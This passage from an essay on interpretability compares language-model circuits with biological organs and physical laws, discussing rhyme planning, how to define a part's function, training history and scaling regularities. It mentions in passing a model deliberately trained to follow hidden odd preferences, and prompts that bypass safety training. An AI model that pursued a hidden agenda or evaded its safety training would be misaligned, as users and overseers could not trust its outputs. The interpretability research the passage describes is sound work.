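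The contrast is less sharp when a model writes more than one token. Each new token becomes part of the input, and the model can use what it computed at earlier positions when it processes later ones. Lindsey and colleagues studied a poem whose first line ends with "grab it" and whose second line, written by Haiku, ends with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

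The circuit for this rhyme spans a whole line of text as well as layers. A graph for the final word alone would miss how the plan shaped the words before it. The model therefore has something like an organism's continuing processes, though each pass runs in only one direction. The circuit's boundary depends on how much of the text a researcher treats as one behaviour.

### What a part is for

Biologists distinguish the heart's function, pumping blood, from its other effects, such as making a thumping sound. They say that a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning. A module in the full sense needs a function of its own, so anyone who calls a circuit a module should be able to distinguish the circuit's function from its other effects.

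Mace follows an account on which a part's function is the role it plays in a larger system. In neuroscience, the larger system is often the behaving animal, and a part that fails to play its role is dysfunctional. For a language model, people can choose different larger systems, such as the network that predicts text or the assistant that is supposed to help someone.

Whether a circuit has malfunctioned can depend on whether it is judged by its training or by the user's needs. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cater to a list of odd preferences, including one for chocolate in recipes. When a user asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Most of the support for this answer came from general cooking features, such as those for herbs, and a smaller part came from features that represent the list of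 preferences. The circuit worked perfectly by the standard of its training, but it malfunctioned for a user who wants soup.

Ordinary models also have unclear cases. Lindsey and colleagues often saw late-layer features that become active just before a particular word and make it less likely. One such feature lowers the probability of "Austin" in the Dallas prompt. The researchers suspect, but aren't sure, that these features regulate the model's confidence. If so, the features are useful, but otherwise they may be a flaw or a leftover. Ablating the "Austin" feature would raise that word's probability in either case, so it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

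The lesion studies avoid some of this difficulty by using healthy human speech as the standard. That standard is reasonable for describing a model's output, and Roll and colleagues insist that their symptom names are descriptions, not diagnoses. But it doesn't establish that grammar, or anything else, was the damaged part's function.

### Training in place of evolution

One way to justify saying that a part has a function is to look at its history. Many philosophers say that the heart is for pumping because pumping led natural selection to preserve hearts. Training could play a similar role for models. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Naomi Saphra adapts a remark by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky and says that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent. This is the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during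 training.

Saphra's main example is neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to a single category, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, the network performed better, which is a warning against assuming that a network needs the parts that look important. The neurons may be vestigial, like an organ that has lost its use.

Ablation after training can't always reveal what a neuron does. If switching off a neuron makes a model worse at French, the neuron might contribute to French, or it might just interact strongly with many other parts, so that any disturbance spreads. Saphra suggests checking whether a structure and an ability appear together during training. In one kind of language model, an internal structure formed first, and right afterwards the model improved quickly on difficult points of grammar. Comparing many training runs with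 different random starting points strengthens the evidence, because a link that holds across runs is unlikely to be an accident of one model.

This is good evidence about function, and it doesn't depend on a researcher's choice of ablation. But it is hard to get, because companies rarely release models from partway through training, and hardly ever from several runs.

Training resembles natural selection less closely than it resembles a history in general. Selection acts on a population of organisms that vary and reproduce, whereas gradient descent changes all the weights of one model together, in whatever direction reduces its errors. Olah speculates that something like competition can still occur inside the model. If two circuits compute similar things and one does it better, the other may receive less and less useful gradient until its neurons come to compute something else. This assumes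 that the model already has separate circuits.

Training history also doesn't solve the boundary problem. Every part that survives training might have helped reduce errors, so error reduction alone doesn't distinguish one part's function from another's. Researchers still have to specify which predictions a part improved, which again requires choosing a task. Training history is more useful for ruling functions out. If a model was already good at a task long before a circuit formed, the circuit didn't give it that ability.

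### Looking for laws instead of parts

Some researchers think that interpretability should take physics as its model and put less effort into cataloguing parts. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. Olah says that analogies with physics encourage people to zoom out, while analogies with biology encourage them to look at details.

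Scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, data and training computation, are regularities of this kind. Many different networks also seem to follow similar paths through training, and researchers can often translate one network's internal representations into another's with a linear map. Researchers can establish all of these regularities without deciding where a circuit ends. The regularities could also explain why Hu and colleagues' fifth principle sometimes leads away from individual features and towards larger recurring structures.

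But a law about averages may not include what an engineer needs to know. If a single strange prompt bypasses a model's safety training, the cause may be a narrow interaction between a few features that would barely change any quantity measured over the whole model. Finding it still requires tracing what happened on that prompt. Researchers could use physics-like laws to predict which kinds of structure a new model is likely to have, but not to identify which parts to disable.
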